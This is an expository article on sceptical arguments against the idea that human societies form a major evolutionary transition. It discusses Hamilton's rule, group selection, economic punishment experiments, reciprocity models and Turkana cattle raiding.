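# Sceptical arguments that human societies are not undergoing a major evolutionary transition

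## What the claim of a human transition says

A major evolutionary transition is an event in the history of life in which a new, higher-level individual arose or the way organisms inherit information changed. The term became established after Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1995) listed such events in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, from the origin of life through complex cells, many-celled bodies and animal societies to human language. Some biologists now hold that people have become, or have partly become, parts of a larger organism, and that human societies therefore belong on the list in the same sense as bodies and bee colonies. Other biologists, along with some philosophers and psychologists, disagree.

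The comparison between a society and an organism is much older than the theory of major evolutionary transitions. Herbert Spencer built a good part of his sociology on it in the nineteenth century. As Carmel recounts in *Human societal development* (2023), scientists took it up again from the mid-1990s as a hypothesis about evolution. Besides a likeness, this hypothesis requires that some process turns groups of organisms into organisms, and that human groups have gone through at least part of it.

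### Three transitions

The cells of animals, plants and fungi are larger and more complex than bacteria. They keep their DNA in a nucleus and contain mitochondria, small compartments that supply the cell with energy. Mitochondria descend from a free-living bacterium that began living inside another simple cell well over a billion years ago. Biologists still disagree about the order of events. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) describes two main accounts. In one, the host could already engulf prey when the bacterium arrived. In the other, it gained that ability later, using energy the bacterium supplied. In both accounts, the host and its mitochondria now form a single cell, and a mitochondrion cannot reproduce outside it.

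Bodies began with cells that stayed together after dividing. A clump of cells may survive better than a single cell merely because it is bigger, and its cells can specialise. In most animals a few cells, the germ line, give rise to eggs and sperm, while skin, muscle and nerve cells die with the animal. Szathmáry counts more than twenty independent origins of many-celled life but says that only plants, animals and fungi evolved spectacular forms.

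Ants, termites and some bees and wasps have taken a similar step, with whole animals in place of cells. A queen lays the eggs, and workers, which are sterile in many species, forage, nurse the young and defend the nest. Biologists call this reproductive division of labour, meaning that some members reproduce and others do not. It is the colony's counterpart to the split between the germ line and the rest of the body.

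A part that exploits the rest can often leave more copies of itself, so every transition needs something to limit exploitation. Szathmáry uses a distinction from the biologist David Queller to describe two ways of limiting it. In a "fraternal" transition, units of the same kind join. The cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg, and insect workers are usually daughters of the queen whose eggs they tend, so a part that helps the whole also spreads its own genes. In an "egalitarian" transition, units of different kinds join, such as a bacterium and its host. They share no recent ancestor, and fairness in reproduction keeps them together, since neither can multiply at the other's expense. Szathmáry finds features of both types in human society, but it fits neither well, because its members belong to one species, most are not close kin, and nearly all can have children.

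### The criteria of 1995

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry described a major transition as a change in how organisms store and transmit information, and also as a change after which entities that once replicated independently "can replicate only as part of a larger whole".

Language is on the list because it is a new way to store and transmit information. Szathmáry distinguishes inheritance systems by how much they can carry. A system with limited heredity, such as a small repertoire of calls, can pass on only a few types, while one with unlimited heredity, such as DNA or a language with grammar, can pass on far more messages than there will ever be individuals to carry them. This makes open-ended cultural change possible. Human societies are on the list together with language because people who can talk can negotiate who does what, even when they are not relatives. Szathmáry's revised 2015 list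 still ends with "societies with natural language".

Szathmáry is guarded about whether those societies are also new individuals. He does not think they are individuals in the way a body, a termite mound or a beehive is, because human families and local groups are too transitory for a major transition "in a purely biological sense". He accepts the claim only in another sense, in which traditions, rules and laws hold the group together and most of the evolution that matters is cultural.

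An event can meet one of the two criteria without meeting the other. When DNA replaced RNA as the store of genetic information, no new level of organism appeared. Szathmáry still defends the double definition as "a feature rather than a bug", because new levels tend to need new inheritance. When a liver cell divides, for example, its daughter cells must inherit its identity as a liver cell, or the body could not keep its specialised parts. The philosopher of science Samir Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, an article that shares its title with the book, would drop the information criterion because he finds the notion murky. He also thinks that a general theory needs a class of events that are objectively alike, and that only the formation of higher-level units provides one. His definition excludes the origin of the genetic code, the origin of sex and human language. Humans would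 then count only if their societies had become higher-level units.

Biologists call that narrower event an evolutionary transition in individuality. Formerly independent organisms become parts of a new individual that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, ties this to units of selection, which are entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so that natural selection can act on them. In a completed transition, the whole has become such a unit, and the parts usually can no longer reproduce on their own.

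A society can be large and harmonious without undergoing a major transition. The biologist Andrew Bourke, whose scheme Szathmáry adopts, divides a transition into three stages: the formation of a social group, its maintenance, and its transformation into an individual. Human societies have plainly formed and lasted, but the two sides disagree about the transformation.

### Hamilton's rule and selection between groups

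Helping others at a cost to oneself looks like a trait that natural selection should remove. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 when it does not. His rule is that a gene for helping spreads when

*rB* − *C* > 0,

where *C* is what the helper loses in offspring, *B* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is relatedness: how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's trait. Suppose an animal forgoes one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more. Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2, so the sum is 3/2 − 1, which is positive, and the trait spreads. For a first cousin *r* is 1/8, the sum is 3/8 − 1, and the trait dies out. Between the cells of one body *r* is close to 1, which is why a skin cell can work for the whole and leave no line of its own. Between two strangers in a city it is close to 0, and genetic relatedness cannot then support any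 real sacrifice. Help that the recipient later repays is another matter. *C* is a net cost over a lifetime, and if repayment makes it negative the inequality holds even at *r* = 0.

Multilevel selection is another way of accounting for evolutionary change, which divides selection into a part within groups and a part between groups. Suppose a population of twenty animals is split into two groups of ten, one with eight altruists and one with two. Without altruism, each animal would leave ten offspring. Each altruist gives up one of its own offspring and thereby adds half an offspring to every member of its group, including itself. In the group with eight altruists, an altruist leaves 13 offspring and a non-altruist 14. In the other group, the figures are 10 and 11. Altruists do worse than their neighbours in both groups. But the group with more altruists produces so many more offspring that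 altruists leave 124 of the 240 in total, and their share of the population rises from 50 to 51.7 per cent. Selection between groups raised their share by 3 percentage points, and selection within groups lowered it by 1.3.

Hamilton's rule gives the same result. Each altruist provides a total benefit of 5 at a cost of 1. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68 per cent altruists, against 50 per cent in the population, which gives an *r* of 0.36 (the excess of 18 points, out of a possible 50). Then 0.36 × 5 − 1 is 0.8, which is positive. In *Social Revolution*, a review of Bourke's book, the philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that the two methods always predict the same direction of change if researchers measure the quantities accurately. So a sceptic who credits kinship and a proponent who credits group selection may be describing the same process in different notation. They disagree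 about the facts only if they disagree about whether the helper bore a net cost, what made the groups differ, or whether groups themselves reproduce.

In the example, the animals leave offspring but the groups do not, and a group's success is only the average success of its members. Theorists distinguish this case from one in which groups produce daughter groups and selection acts among those. Szathmáry, following Okasha, closely links major transitions to the shift from counting members' offspring to counting the group's own offspring. Honeybee colonies have made this shift. A colony succeeds by sending out swarms and males, and an ordinary worker's own offspring hardly count towards the colony's success.

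Cultural group selection is the spread of group-beneficial norms because groups that hold them outcompete others or because others imitate them. A people with a rule that everyone turns out to defend the herd may drive off its neighbours, or the neighbours may see that the rule works and adopt it. In Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's theory, conformity and the punishment of norm-breakers keep each group uniform and distinct from the next. Genetic relatedness can then be low, since newcomers can adopt the local norms without sharing the local genes. Birch notes that one could rewrite any such model in Hamilton's terms, with "cultural relatedness" replacing genetic relatedness, but that nobody is sure how to measure it. Borrowing norms also makes groups less like organisms. Szathmáry compares it to an early phase of bacterial life, when genes moved freely between lineages.

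### Stalled, or already made

The evolutionary biologist Stearns (2007) put the human claim cautiously, asking in *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition* whether people began the transition from individual to group and then stopped. His outline for a planned book, *Hierarchical Selection and the Human Condition*, gives a reason to suspect so. Until 300 to 500 generations ago, people lived in small groups of close relatives. Agriculture then put them into large groups of distant relatives, which lowered relatedness within groups (Hamilton's *r*). Stearns asks whether this shift in the balance of selection is preventing the transition from the individual, through the family, to the larger group. He connects the unfinished transition with a tension familiar to most people, between their own interests and those of their group.

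Wilson, Van Vugt and O'Gorman (2008), in *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions*, went much further. They think early human evolution was probably a major transition that turned ancestral groups into "the primate equivalent of bodies or beehives". By their definition, a transition occurs when selection between groups dominates selection within them, which requires something to suppress the advantages that members can gain over one another. They argue that ordinary social control did this in small-scale societies. People could easily spot someone who took advantage, talk about it and punish it with little effort or risk to themselves, so no one person could dominate. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm has described this arrangement among hunter-gatherers, and Wilson and colleagues call it guarded egalitarianism. Because it limited differences within groups, differences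 between groups mattered relatively more.

They also list three hallmarks of a transition and find all three in humans. Transitions are rare, with only about 15 origins for all the social insects. Transitions have momentous consequences, as human expansion did for other hominids and thousands of other species. And they are never complete, since even bodies contain genes that spread at the expense of the rest.

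The hallmarks are weak evidence. Powered flight evolved once among mammals, and bats then spread over most of the world, yet nobody thinks of a bat as a new level of individual. The third hallmark also makes the claim hard to refute, because a proponent can attribute any amount of conflict within human groups to incompleteness. The claim therefore depends mainly on the argument about social control, but the definition used there is easy to meet. In the invented population of twenty animals, selection between groups outweighed selection within them for the one trait considered, yet nobody would call ten such animals an organism. Wilson and colleagues mean that selection between groups outweighs selection within them across a species' social life as a whole, which is a far stronger condition, but they do not measure it.

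ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) restates the position but concedes that human groups are, in Richerson's phrase, "crude superorganisms". It also disagrees with Stearns about farming. Stearns thinks agriculture may be blocking the transition, whereas the 2022 essay holds that the transition came long before agriculture, which let societies grow by many orders of magnitude through selection among cultures. Other proponents choose other dates. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023), an introduction by Carmel, Shavit and colleagues to a journal issue on the subject, describes one proposal that places the new individual in tribes more than half a million years ago and another that places it in the first farming settlements. The editors call the field "still largely speculative", and they gave the last word in the issue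 to a sceptic, the biologist Daniel McShea.

### Three denials

None of the sceptics denies that the rise of human societies was a major event in the history of life. Okasha removes language from the list of transitions because he wants the list to record something other than how important each author finds an event, not because he thinks language is trivial. Nejad Kourki writes of historical changes of great impact and would keep trying to explain them. They and other sceptics each reject one of three more specific claims, and a person can reject any one of these and accept the other two.

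Some deny that human cooperation needs a group-level explanation. Hamilton's rule explains why people help relatives. People also help when they benefit from it, through reciprocity, where the recipient or others who learn of the help will help in return, and through reputation, where what others know of their past conduct brings them gains or losses. If these benefits make up for what the helper gives up, selection within groups already favours helping, and selection between groups has no opposing pressure to overcome. This argument most directly challenges Wilson and colleagues. To answer it, a proponent needs cases in which people take a net loss for their group and expect nothing back, or cases in which the benefits themselves depend on norms that spread by competition between groups. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes the denial furthest, and regards "group selection" as little more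 than a metaphor when writers apply it to societies.

Others deny that societies are units of selection. They can do so while accepting that people make real sacrifices for their groups and that competition between groups has spread the norms that require them. Nejad Kourki's test is whether societies reproduce autonomously, as members of a population in which some leave more daughter societies than others. He argues that they seldom do, and McShea reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the ways selection can work. A proponent can reply that the test is too strict for culture, in which groups may succeed by growing, lasting or having their customs copied. Nejad Kourki responds that the theory of transitions explains adaptation through reproduction, and loses its explanatory power without it.

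The remaining objection is to the word "transition" itself. Stearns's question presupposes a path from solitary life through cooperation to a new organism, with humans somewhere along it. Okasha warns against assuming this, because intermediate levels of cooperation may be stable in their own right, and full transitions may be rare accidents that need unusual conditions. If so, a cooperative species that stays as it is has not stalled on the way to becoming a new organism. The evidence for or against an inherent tendency towards larger units is thin, since any observed trend in that direction could occur with such a tendency or, given suitable opposing forces, without one. Nejad Kourki rejects a human transition in individuality but thinks the broader idea of a major transition may still be useful for human history, provided its explanations are fitted to culture and not carried over from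 cells and bees.

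## Anonymous punishment games and the reciprocity explanation

If people help one another because the help is returned, they should stop when nobody can repay them or learn what they did. Economists test this in the laboratory by paying volunteers according to their choices, keeping them anonymous, and letting each pair or group meet only once. Many volunteers still help, and some pay to punish those who do not. Proponents of group selection have relied on this result for more than twenty years because the volunteers seem to make a net sacrifice for non-relatives, which neither kinship nor reciprocity can explain.

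### Paying to punish a stranger

The standard experiment is the public goods game. *Explaining altruistic behavior in humans* (Gintis, Bowles and colleagues, 2003) describes a version in which four anonymous players receive 20 points each and decide how many to put into a common account. Every point in the account returns 0.4 points to each of the four, whoever put it there. A player who contributes one point therefore loses 0.6 points overall, while the other three gain 1.2 between them.

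| One player's earnings | The other three contribute 20 each | The other three contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes 20 | 32 | 8 |
| Contributes nothing | 44 | 20 |

Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 points more by keeping everything than by contributing everything. Yet if all four players contribute everything, each ends with 32 points, compared with the 20 they started with if nobody contributes. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute, the free rider ends with 44 points and the others with 24 each. Gintis and colleagues report that players begin by contributing about half their points on average, but contributions fall over ten rounds until most players behave selfishly.

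*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, reported experiments in which players could see what each member of their group had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Fehr and Gächter's later paper, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), became the standard citation in the argument over group selection. In it, 240 students played six rounds with punishment and six without, in groups of four with the payoffs above. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody played with the same person twice within a set of six. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 unit and the target 3.

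Suppose the three contributors each spend 3 units on punishing the free rider. He loses 27 of his 44 units and ends with 17, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. Each punisher drops from 24 to 21. If the free rider contributes more next time, the gain goes to three new partners rather than to the punishers.

About 84 per cent of the students punished someone at least once in the six rounds, and about a third did so more than five times. In roughly three-quarters of the cases, someone who had contributed more than the group's average punished someone who had contributed less. The threat of punishment raised contributions even though students had never met their punishers before. In the last round with punishment, about 39 per cent of the students contributed everything they had, whereas in the last round without it, about 59 per cent contributed nothing. Students said they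 would feel strong anger towards a free rider, which Fehr and Gächter took to be the immediate motive for punishing.

In terms of Hamilton's rule, the punisher bears a cost *C*, the beneficiaries are strangers with *r* near 0, and the design removes the repayment that could turn the cost into a gain. Gintis and colleagues call the disposition behind such behaviour strong reciprocity, meaning a readiness to cooperate, and to punish those who violate norms of cooperation, even when repayment is implausible. Fehr and Henrich use the same term for people who repay gifts and punish unfairness in anonymous one-shot encounters. Strong reciprocity also appears in other experiments. In a simulated labour market with 141 students, "employers" could pay 1 unit to raise or lower an employee's earnings by 2.5 after the work was done. Although they would never deal with that employee again, they punished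 68 per cent of the time when an employee fell short of the contract and rewarded 70 per cent of the time when one exceeded it.

Gintis and colleagues do not dispute Hamilton's reasoning, so they turn to multilevel selection and to models in which genes and culture evolve together. In a model that Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson published in 2003, punishers lose less when fewer people need punishing. Where nearly everyone cooperates, they do only slightly worse than cooperators who never punish. Selection within the group then works only weakly against punishers, and a modest advantage for groups with many of them can outweigh it. The argument thus starts from the laboratory result that people punish at a loss and concludes that past competition between groups made them do so. The sceptics challenge both the result and the inference drawn from it.

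### Why helping a stranger can pay

Reciprocity can be direct, when the recipient returns the help, or indirect, when others do. Neither can operate in a truly anonymous, one-shot game. But human psychology evolved outside such games, and an ancestral forager who met a stranger could not know that they would never meet again. If the forager would lose 1 by helping and gain 5 from a continuing partnership, helping is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of meeting again exceeds one in five. If the partnership is worth 100, any chance above one in a hundred is enough.

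The evolutionary psychologists Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated this in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*. They paired 500 agents at random in each generation and had each pair play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other a larger benefit. Some pairs played once, and others played repeatedly, for an average of between 2 and 100 rounds. Before playing, each agent received a noisy cue about which kind of pair it belonged to. Agents that chose to cooperate played tit-for-tat, helping in the first round and then copying their partner's last move, while agents that chose to defect never helped. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, with mutation, for 10,000 generations. Delton and colleagues ran the simulation four times for each of 750 combinations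 of the benefit (1.5 to 10), the share of one-shot pairs (10 to 90 per cent) and the reliability of the cue.

In one set of simulations, agents formed the most accurate possible belief about whether an encounter was one-shot. Their probability of cooperating when they believed it was one-shot started near zero and could evolve. In one condition, half of all pairs met only once, the benefit of cooperation was 3, and agents who believed an encounter was one-shot were wrong 16 per cent of the time. These agents evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of the encounters they believed were one-shot when repeated pairs played for 5 rounds on average, and in 96 per cent when they played for 10. When a clearer cue reduced the error rate to 7 per cent, agents still cooperated in 47 per cent of such encounters at an average of 10 rounds.

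The payoffs make this less strange. Over five rounds, two cooperators earn 2 each per round, 10 in total. Defecting against a tit-for-tat player earns 3 once and nothing after that, so an agent that mistakes a lasting partnership for a single meeting gives up 7. An agent that mistakes a single meeting for a lasting partnership loses 1. If the chance of a lasting partnership is 16 per cent, cooperating has an expected gain of 1.12 and an expected loss of 0.84.

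Delton and colleagues also ran the reverse case, in which agents always acted on their beliefs but the amount of evidence they needed to form one could evolve. With the same modest benefit, agents evolved to cooperate in about 60 per cent of encounters that were actually one-shot and to defect in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. Adding accidental defections and a harsher strategy that never forgives a defection weakened the effect but did not remove it. Cooperation failed mainly where partnerships were short and benefits small, conditions that work against reciprocity in general.

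This explanation improves on an older sceptical argument, that people in laboratories fail to notice that the game is one-shot. Fehr and Henrich had objected that people do notice, and cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Agents in the simulation also notice most of the time, and help anyway. Pinker and other critics of group selection have adopted much the same explanation. *Meeting now suggests we will meet again* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2013) added a reason for ancestral people to expect another meeting. People who happen to be in the same place today tend to be near each other later, so even a chance encounter makes a second more likely.

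Zimmermann and Efferson concluded that, once the model specifies the agents' psychology fully enough for selection to act on, the behaviour that evolves is what an unbiased, rational agent would choose. The sum above supports their conclusion, since 1.12 exceeds 0.84 without any bias. But in a laboratory, an unbiased agent who believed the experimenter's assurance that the game was one-shot would put the chance of a second meeting close to zero and keep the money. To explain the laboratory result, a sceptic must therefore add that some part of the mind discounts the assurance, or that the habit of helping is too general to switch off for a single game. Delton and colleagues take the first position, arguing that what people report believing can differ from the assessment that guides their choices. They cite experiments in which generosity fell when anonymity was made obvious and rose when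 a pair of stylised eyes was in view. The evidence about eyes has not held up well, as two meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues in 2017 found no general increase in generosity from such images.

### Which strategies the agents may use

Matthew Zefferman (2013) reran the simulation with a wider choice of strategies. He released the results as a preprint, *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, and published them the following year. With the original two strategies, he reproduced the original result. When he replaced permanent defection with a strategy that defects once, then repents and cooperates if the partner is still there, one-shot cooperation became less common. In the preprint's last treatment, he used a repentant defector that turns hostile if its partner retaliates. It faced a mixture of tit-for-tat players and more forgiving ones, who retaliate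 only after two defections in a row. One-shot cooperation nearly vanished in all 750 combinations of settings.

A forgiving player does not retaliate against the first defection, so the defector avoids helping in the first round and still receives cooperation from the second round on. Tit-for-tat players do retaliate, which leads to endless mutual defection with the repentant strategy. Forgiving players therefore outcompete them, and defectors then exploit the forgiving players.

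Zefferman also analysed the extreme case where agents get no cue, which should favour cooperation most. A population can settle into helping or into defecting, and the state it spends more time in over the long run is called risk-dominant. One-shot cooperation was risk-dominant in 163 of 250 combinations with the original strategies, in 106 with the simple repentant strategy, and in none with the repentant and forgiving strategies together.

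Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied in a letter titled *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*. They pointed out that in the treatments where cooperation collapsed, defecting in the first round is best even for an agent certain of a long partnership. An agent who mistakes a long partnership for a short one then loses nothing, so their theory also predicts defection with strangers. They had assumed that reciprocity existed and asked only what uncertainty adds to it, and they noted that their opponents assume this too.

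The reply is sound but narrows the claim. Uncertainty can extend cooperation to strangers in a population whose members already open partnerships by helping and withdraw from those who do not. It cannot by itself explain why a population has that convention, when the same game allows many others. Zefferman further concludes that people evolved to learn whatever norms their group follows, because the best opening move depends on local history. Competition between groups can then favour those whose norms yield higher payoffs. In one case he gives, helping first and defecting first are equally likely to become established in an isolated group, and groups that help first get higher payoffs. The evolutionary psychologists have not shown that ancestral groups all settled on helping, nor has Zefferman shown that they varied in the way his argument needs.

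Evidence from living societies gives Zefferman some support. Gintis and colleagues summarise experiments in 15 small-scale societies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Students' average offers typically fall between 43 and 48 per cent. Average offers in the small-scale societies ranged from about 25 to 58 per cent, and how much people dealt in markets and how much they gained by producing together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where large gifts are bids for dominance, many people offered more than half, and others often rejected such offers. A universal disposition to treat strangers as future partners would not predict that pattern on its own, but it could still be the baseline that local custom adjusts.

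### Confusion, revenge and personal gain

Both explanations assume that a contribution in the public goods game is a costly act of help and that the player knows it. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West tested this assumption on 236 people in *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (2013). Some played the usual game. Others put money into a "black box" that they were told returned money according to a mathematical rule. They were not told that their payments also benefited other people. A third set of players also saw how much their group mates earned. People paid about as much into the black box as others gave to a group, and seeing the benefit to others lowered contributions. When Burton-Chellew and West raised the contributor's own return to 1.6 for each unit paid in, contributing everything became the selfish choice, but players still held some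 money back. Giving more than self-interest recommends in one game and less in another looks more like uncertainty about the payoffs than like altruism.

In 2015, Burton-Chellew, Heinrich Nax and West reanalysed the same experiment and found that the rule that best fitted players' choices was one in which they learn to increase their own income. Such learning would explain why contributions fall over successive rounds, and does not require altruists who become disappointed. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and West had 72 people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. Many still gave more when the computers gave more, a pattern economists usually interpret as fairness. Those who misunderstood the game gave more than those who understood it.

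Confusion does not explain all the behaviour in these games. Responders in an ultimatum game often reject offers below 30 per cent, though they almost certainly see that refusing money leaves them with less. A student who pays to reduce a free rider's earnings can also see that his own earnings fall. The confusion experiments also do not explain why play often resembles local custom. The Orma of East Africa recognised the public goods game at once as their *harambee*, a collection for building a road or school, and gave 58 per cent on average.

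The sceptics need a different account of punishment, and Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues offered one in *What Are Punishment and Reputation For?* (2012). If punishment evolved to uphold group norms, people should punish those with a record of cheating, even when they are not at risk themselves. If it evolved as a way of bargaining for better treatment, people should use a partner's record to protect themselves, and should cooperate afterwards with those they have punished, because they have tried to reform them. In every comparison where the two predictions differed, participants behaved as the bargaining theory predicts, and they did not spend money to reform cheats who threatened only others.

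*Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* (2016), by Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, examines the harder case of people who pay to punish someone for mistreating a third person. When participants did not know how the wrongdoer would treat them, they inferred it from how he had treated the other person, and punished accordingly. When they did know, their punishment depended on how he treated them. The experiments show what triggers the motive to punish, and the researchers infer its evolutionary history from that. Group selection might also have favoured a motive based on personal grievance, since people who punish cheats for mistreating them can deter those cheats from mistreating others. But the findings rule out the simplest reading of Fehr and Gächter's result, in which punishers act for the good of the group.

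Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2021) examined whether cooperating and punishing belong to one disposition, as the term strong reciprocity implies. In an experiment with 420 people, they made a minority immune to punishment. The immune players learned to contribute less on average, even though those around them kept contributing. Many of them still punished others for free riding, and people who free ride while punishing free riders are hard to describe as altruists.

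In contrast to these findings, *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* reports that people still pay to punish when nobody will see the punishment until the session ends, and that contributions are as high as when players see it after every round. This is evidence against the idea that punishers mistake the game for a repeated one and are trying to train their partners for profit. It is weaker evidence against Krasnow's account, in which selection favoured anger at mistreatment because it deterred people in the past, since an angry person can punish without calculating whether they will benefit this time.

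### Reciprocity and group competition together

Charles Efferson, Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr (2024) have since modelled both explanations together in *Super-additive cooperation*. They find that neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups is sufficient on its own. The finding on group competition is notable because Fehr ran the original punishment experiments.

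In Efferson and colleagues' game, one player transfers any part of an endowment to another, who receives double the amount and can then transfer something back, which also doubles. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for answering the partner's last move. "Escalating" players give back more than they received where they can, and "de-escalating" players give back less. The game also allows "ambiguous" players, who answer a small transfer with a larger one and a large transfer with a smaller one. Earlier models of reciprocity had generally left out ambiguous strategies.

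Groups had 24 members, of whom 8 or 16 moved to another group each generation, and pairs within a group met 100 times. Repeated interaction produced lasting cooperation under a wide range of conditions when ambiguous strategies were excluded, but cooperation always collapsed when they were included. Once everyone in a group gives generously, players who escalate a little do about as well as players who escalate a lot, so chance changes the mix. Ambiguous players can invade some mixes, and de-escalating players then displace the ambiguous players. Raising the number of meetings from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

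Group competition without repeated meetings sustained cooperation only when few people could migrate, the richer group was very likely to win, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. But when Efferson and colleagues combined group competition with repeated meetings, cooperation often evolved where neither produced it alone, even with high migration. Repeated meetings made generous reciprocity profitable, and competition kept it from drifting into collapse. Players then evolved generous, escalating strategies within the group and stingy, de-escalating ones outside it.

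The researchers compared this prediction with how Ngenika and Perepka people in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea played the game once, with a partner from their own group or the other. First movers gave much more to partners from their own group. Second movers returned more than they received when their partner was from their own group, and less when their partner was from the other. Each of the four combinations of role and pairing had 34 to 37 people, and all came from two groups in one region, so the fit is only suggestive. A norm of generosity to one's own people, which children could learn in a society with no history of group selection, would produce much the same choices. The simulation result is firmer, but it concerns transfers between partners who have no option to punish, so it doesn't explain why people pay to punish strangers.

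For the sceptics this is the most serious challenge in the literature on the games, because it undermines the claim that reciprocity is enough. Delton and colleagues reached cooperation by allowing agents only tit-for-tat or permanent defection, and both Zefferman and Efferson found that cooperation fails when agents have other options. But group competition plays only a modest part in the 2024 models. It helps a population keep a convention under which cooperating already benefits each member, given how the others behave, so nobody has to accept a lifetime loss for the group. Differences between groups made up only about 4 to 7 per cent of the total variation in strategies, compared with 36 per cent in the invented population of twenty animals and close to 100 per cent between human bodies.

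### From punishers to a new individual

Suppose further experiments fully confirmed strong reciprocity, showing that people punish at a real loss because groups of punishers once prevailed. Punishment would then be the kind of social control on which Wilson and colleagues base their case for a human transition. But it would still differ from the control in honeybee colonies, where workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, so a worker can best pass on her genes through the queen. A free rider in Fehr and Gächter's experiment loses some money but keeps his own interests, and the fine does not channel his reproduction, or anyone else's, through the group.

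The experimental group is also an odd model of an organism. It lasts one round and leaves no successors, and punishing an offender benefits whoever meets the offender next, in another group. At most, the games can show that people have a motive to help or punish non-relatives at a cost to themselves. Finding out whether such motives ever made groups succeed or fail as wholes requires studying real groups, and the best-studied cases are those in which people risk their lives for their group.

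## Turkana cattle raids and the incentives to fight

The Turkana are about a million people in the dry north of Kenya. They live by herding cattle, camels, sheep and goats, and they have no central political authority. From time to time, a few hundred Turkana men join to seize livestock from a neighbouring people, and some of them die. Raids like these are a good place to test whether people ever accept a real loss for the sake of a large group of non-relatives.

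As a graduate student, the anthropologist Sarah Mathew studied why Turkana men fight in cattle raids. A grant summary on Grantome lists four explanations she planned to test under the guidance of Robert Boyd. Men might fight to avoid punishment, to gain a reputation as cooperators, to show their qualities to potential mates, or to benefit their relatives. Mathew and Boyd (2011) published the results in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, and both sides of the argument over group selection have since used them.

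### What happens on a raid

Mathew spent nine and a half months in the field between 2008 and 2010. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, she and her Turkana assistants recruited nomadic herders who were visiting a market town, because the settlements around it were at high risk of attack. *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011), a news report on the research, gives the number of men interviewed as 118. Their accounts covered 88 recent raids. The evidence therefore depends on the men's memories and their willingness to talk about a subject as sensitive as cowardice.

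In a stealth raid, a few Turkana men try to steal poorly guarded animals without a fight. In a force raid, a large party sets out expecting combat. Mathew and Boyd found that force raids drew 315 men on average, from several settlements, age groups and grazing territories. Each participant in a force raid gained 11 cows on average, compared with three in a stealth raid, and had about a 1 per cent chance of being killed. A man who joins twenty force raids therefore has roughly an 18 per cent chance of dying in one of them. In one part of Turkana country, cattle raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men.

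Some men try to avoid the danger. According to the news report, men deserted in 43 per cent of the raids, and in 45 per cent somebody did something the others thought deserved punishment. One deserter among 300 men is enough for a raid to be counted, so these figures don't show how common shirking was among individual warriors.

Sanctions range from criticism to fines and beatings. A coward's age-mates usually carry out the beating, typically after tying him to a tree. *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society* (Mathew 2017) describes age-mates as closely bonded men, born within four to seven years of one another, who spend time together at gatherings, while herding and on raids.

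Mathew and Boyd concluded that kinship and personal acquaintance cannot hold such a party together, because most of its members are neither relatives nor everyday companions. Hamilton's *r*, the relatedness between two raiders, is close to zero. Punishment by the community keeps enough of them fighting. They also pointed out that Turkana norms about war benefit the whole group that shares the Turkana language and customs, sometimes at the expense of smaller groups within it.

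### A sacrifice or a good bet

In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), Steven Pinker cites the same study as evidence against group selection. He argues that if natural selection shaped people to benefit their groups at their own expense, self-sacrifice should be deliberate, spontaneous and uncompensated, and people should want it much as they want sweet food. If selection instead shaped people to benefit themselves and their kin while living in groups, they should take risks that benefit them on average, but accept a sure loss only when others use force, reward or deception to get them to. Men who desert unless their companions shame or beat them fit the second prediction much better.

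The rewards of raiding are also consistent with men fighting for their own benefit. ACCORD's *From Cattle Raids to Violence* reports that young men in northern Kenya used to raid to rebuild their herds after a drought or to collect bridewealth, the livestock a man must give to marry. Eleven cows could cover much of what a man needed to marry and have children. Volunteers elsewhere also behave as if they were weighing their own prospects. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that fighting in small-scale societies usually takes the form of a surprise attack, that men join voluntarily and often drop out on the way, and that successful raiders gain status or valuables. Participation is very uneven. Of 137 Yanomamo men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing, 60 per cent had done so once, while a few had taken part in more than ten.

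Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik (2017), in *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies*, show that war can arise without group selection. In their model, men join an attack only if victory would leave them individually better off, and viable wars still occur when the attacking coalition can overpower the defenders.

Private gain explains why a man joins a raid better than it explains why he fights once he is there. In a party of 315, a man who hangs back barely changes the outcome and greatly reduces his own risk, so he does better by hanging back if he still gets his cows. The beatings give him a reason to fight. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the theory, notes more generally that when people punish those who break a norm, following it is in each person's own interest. Fighting may then leave the warrior no worse off, with no sacrifice for group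 selection to explain.

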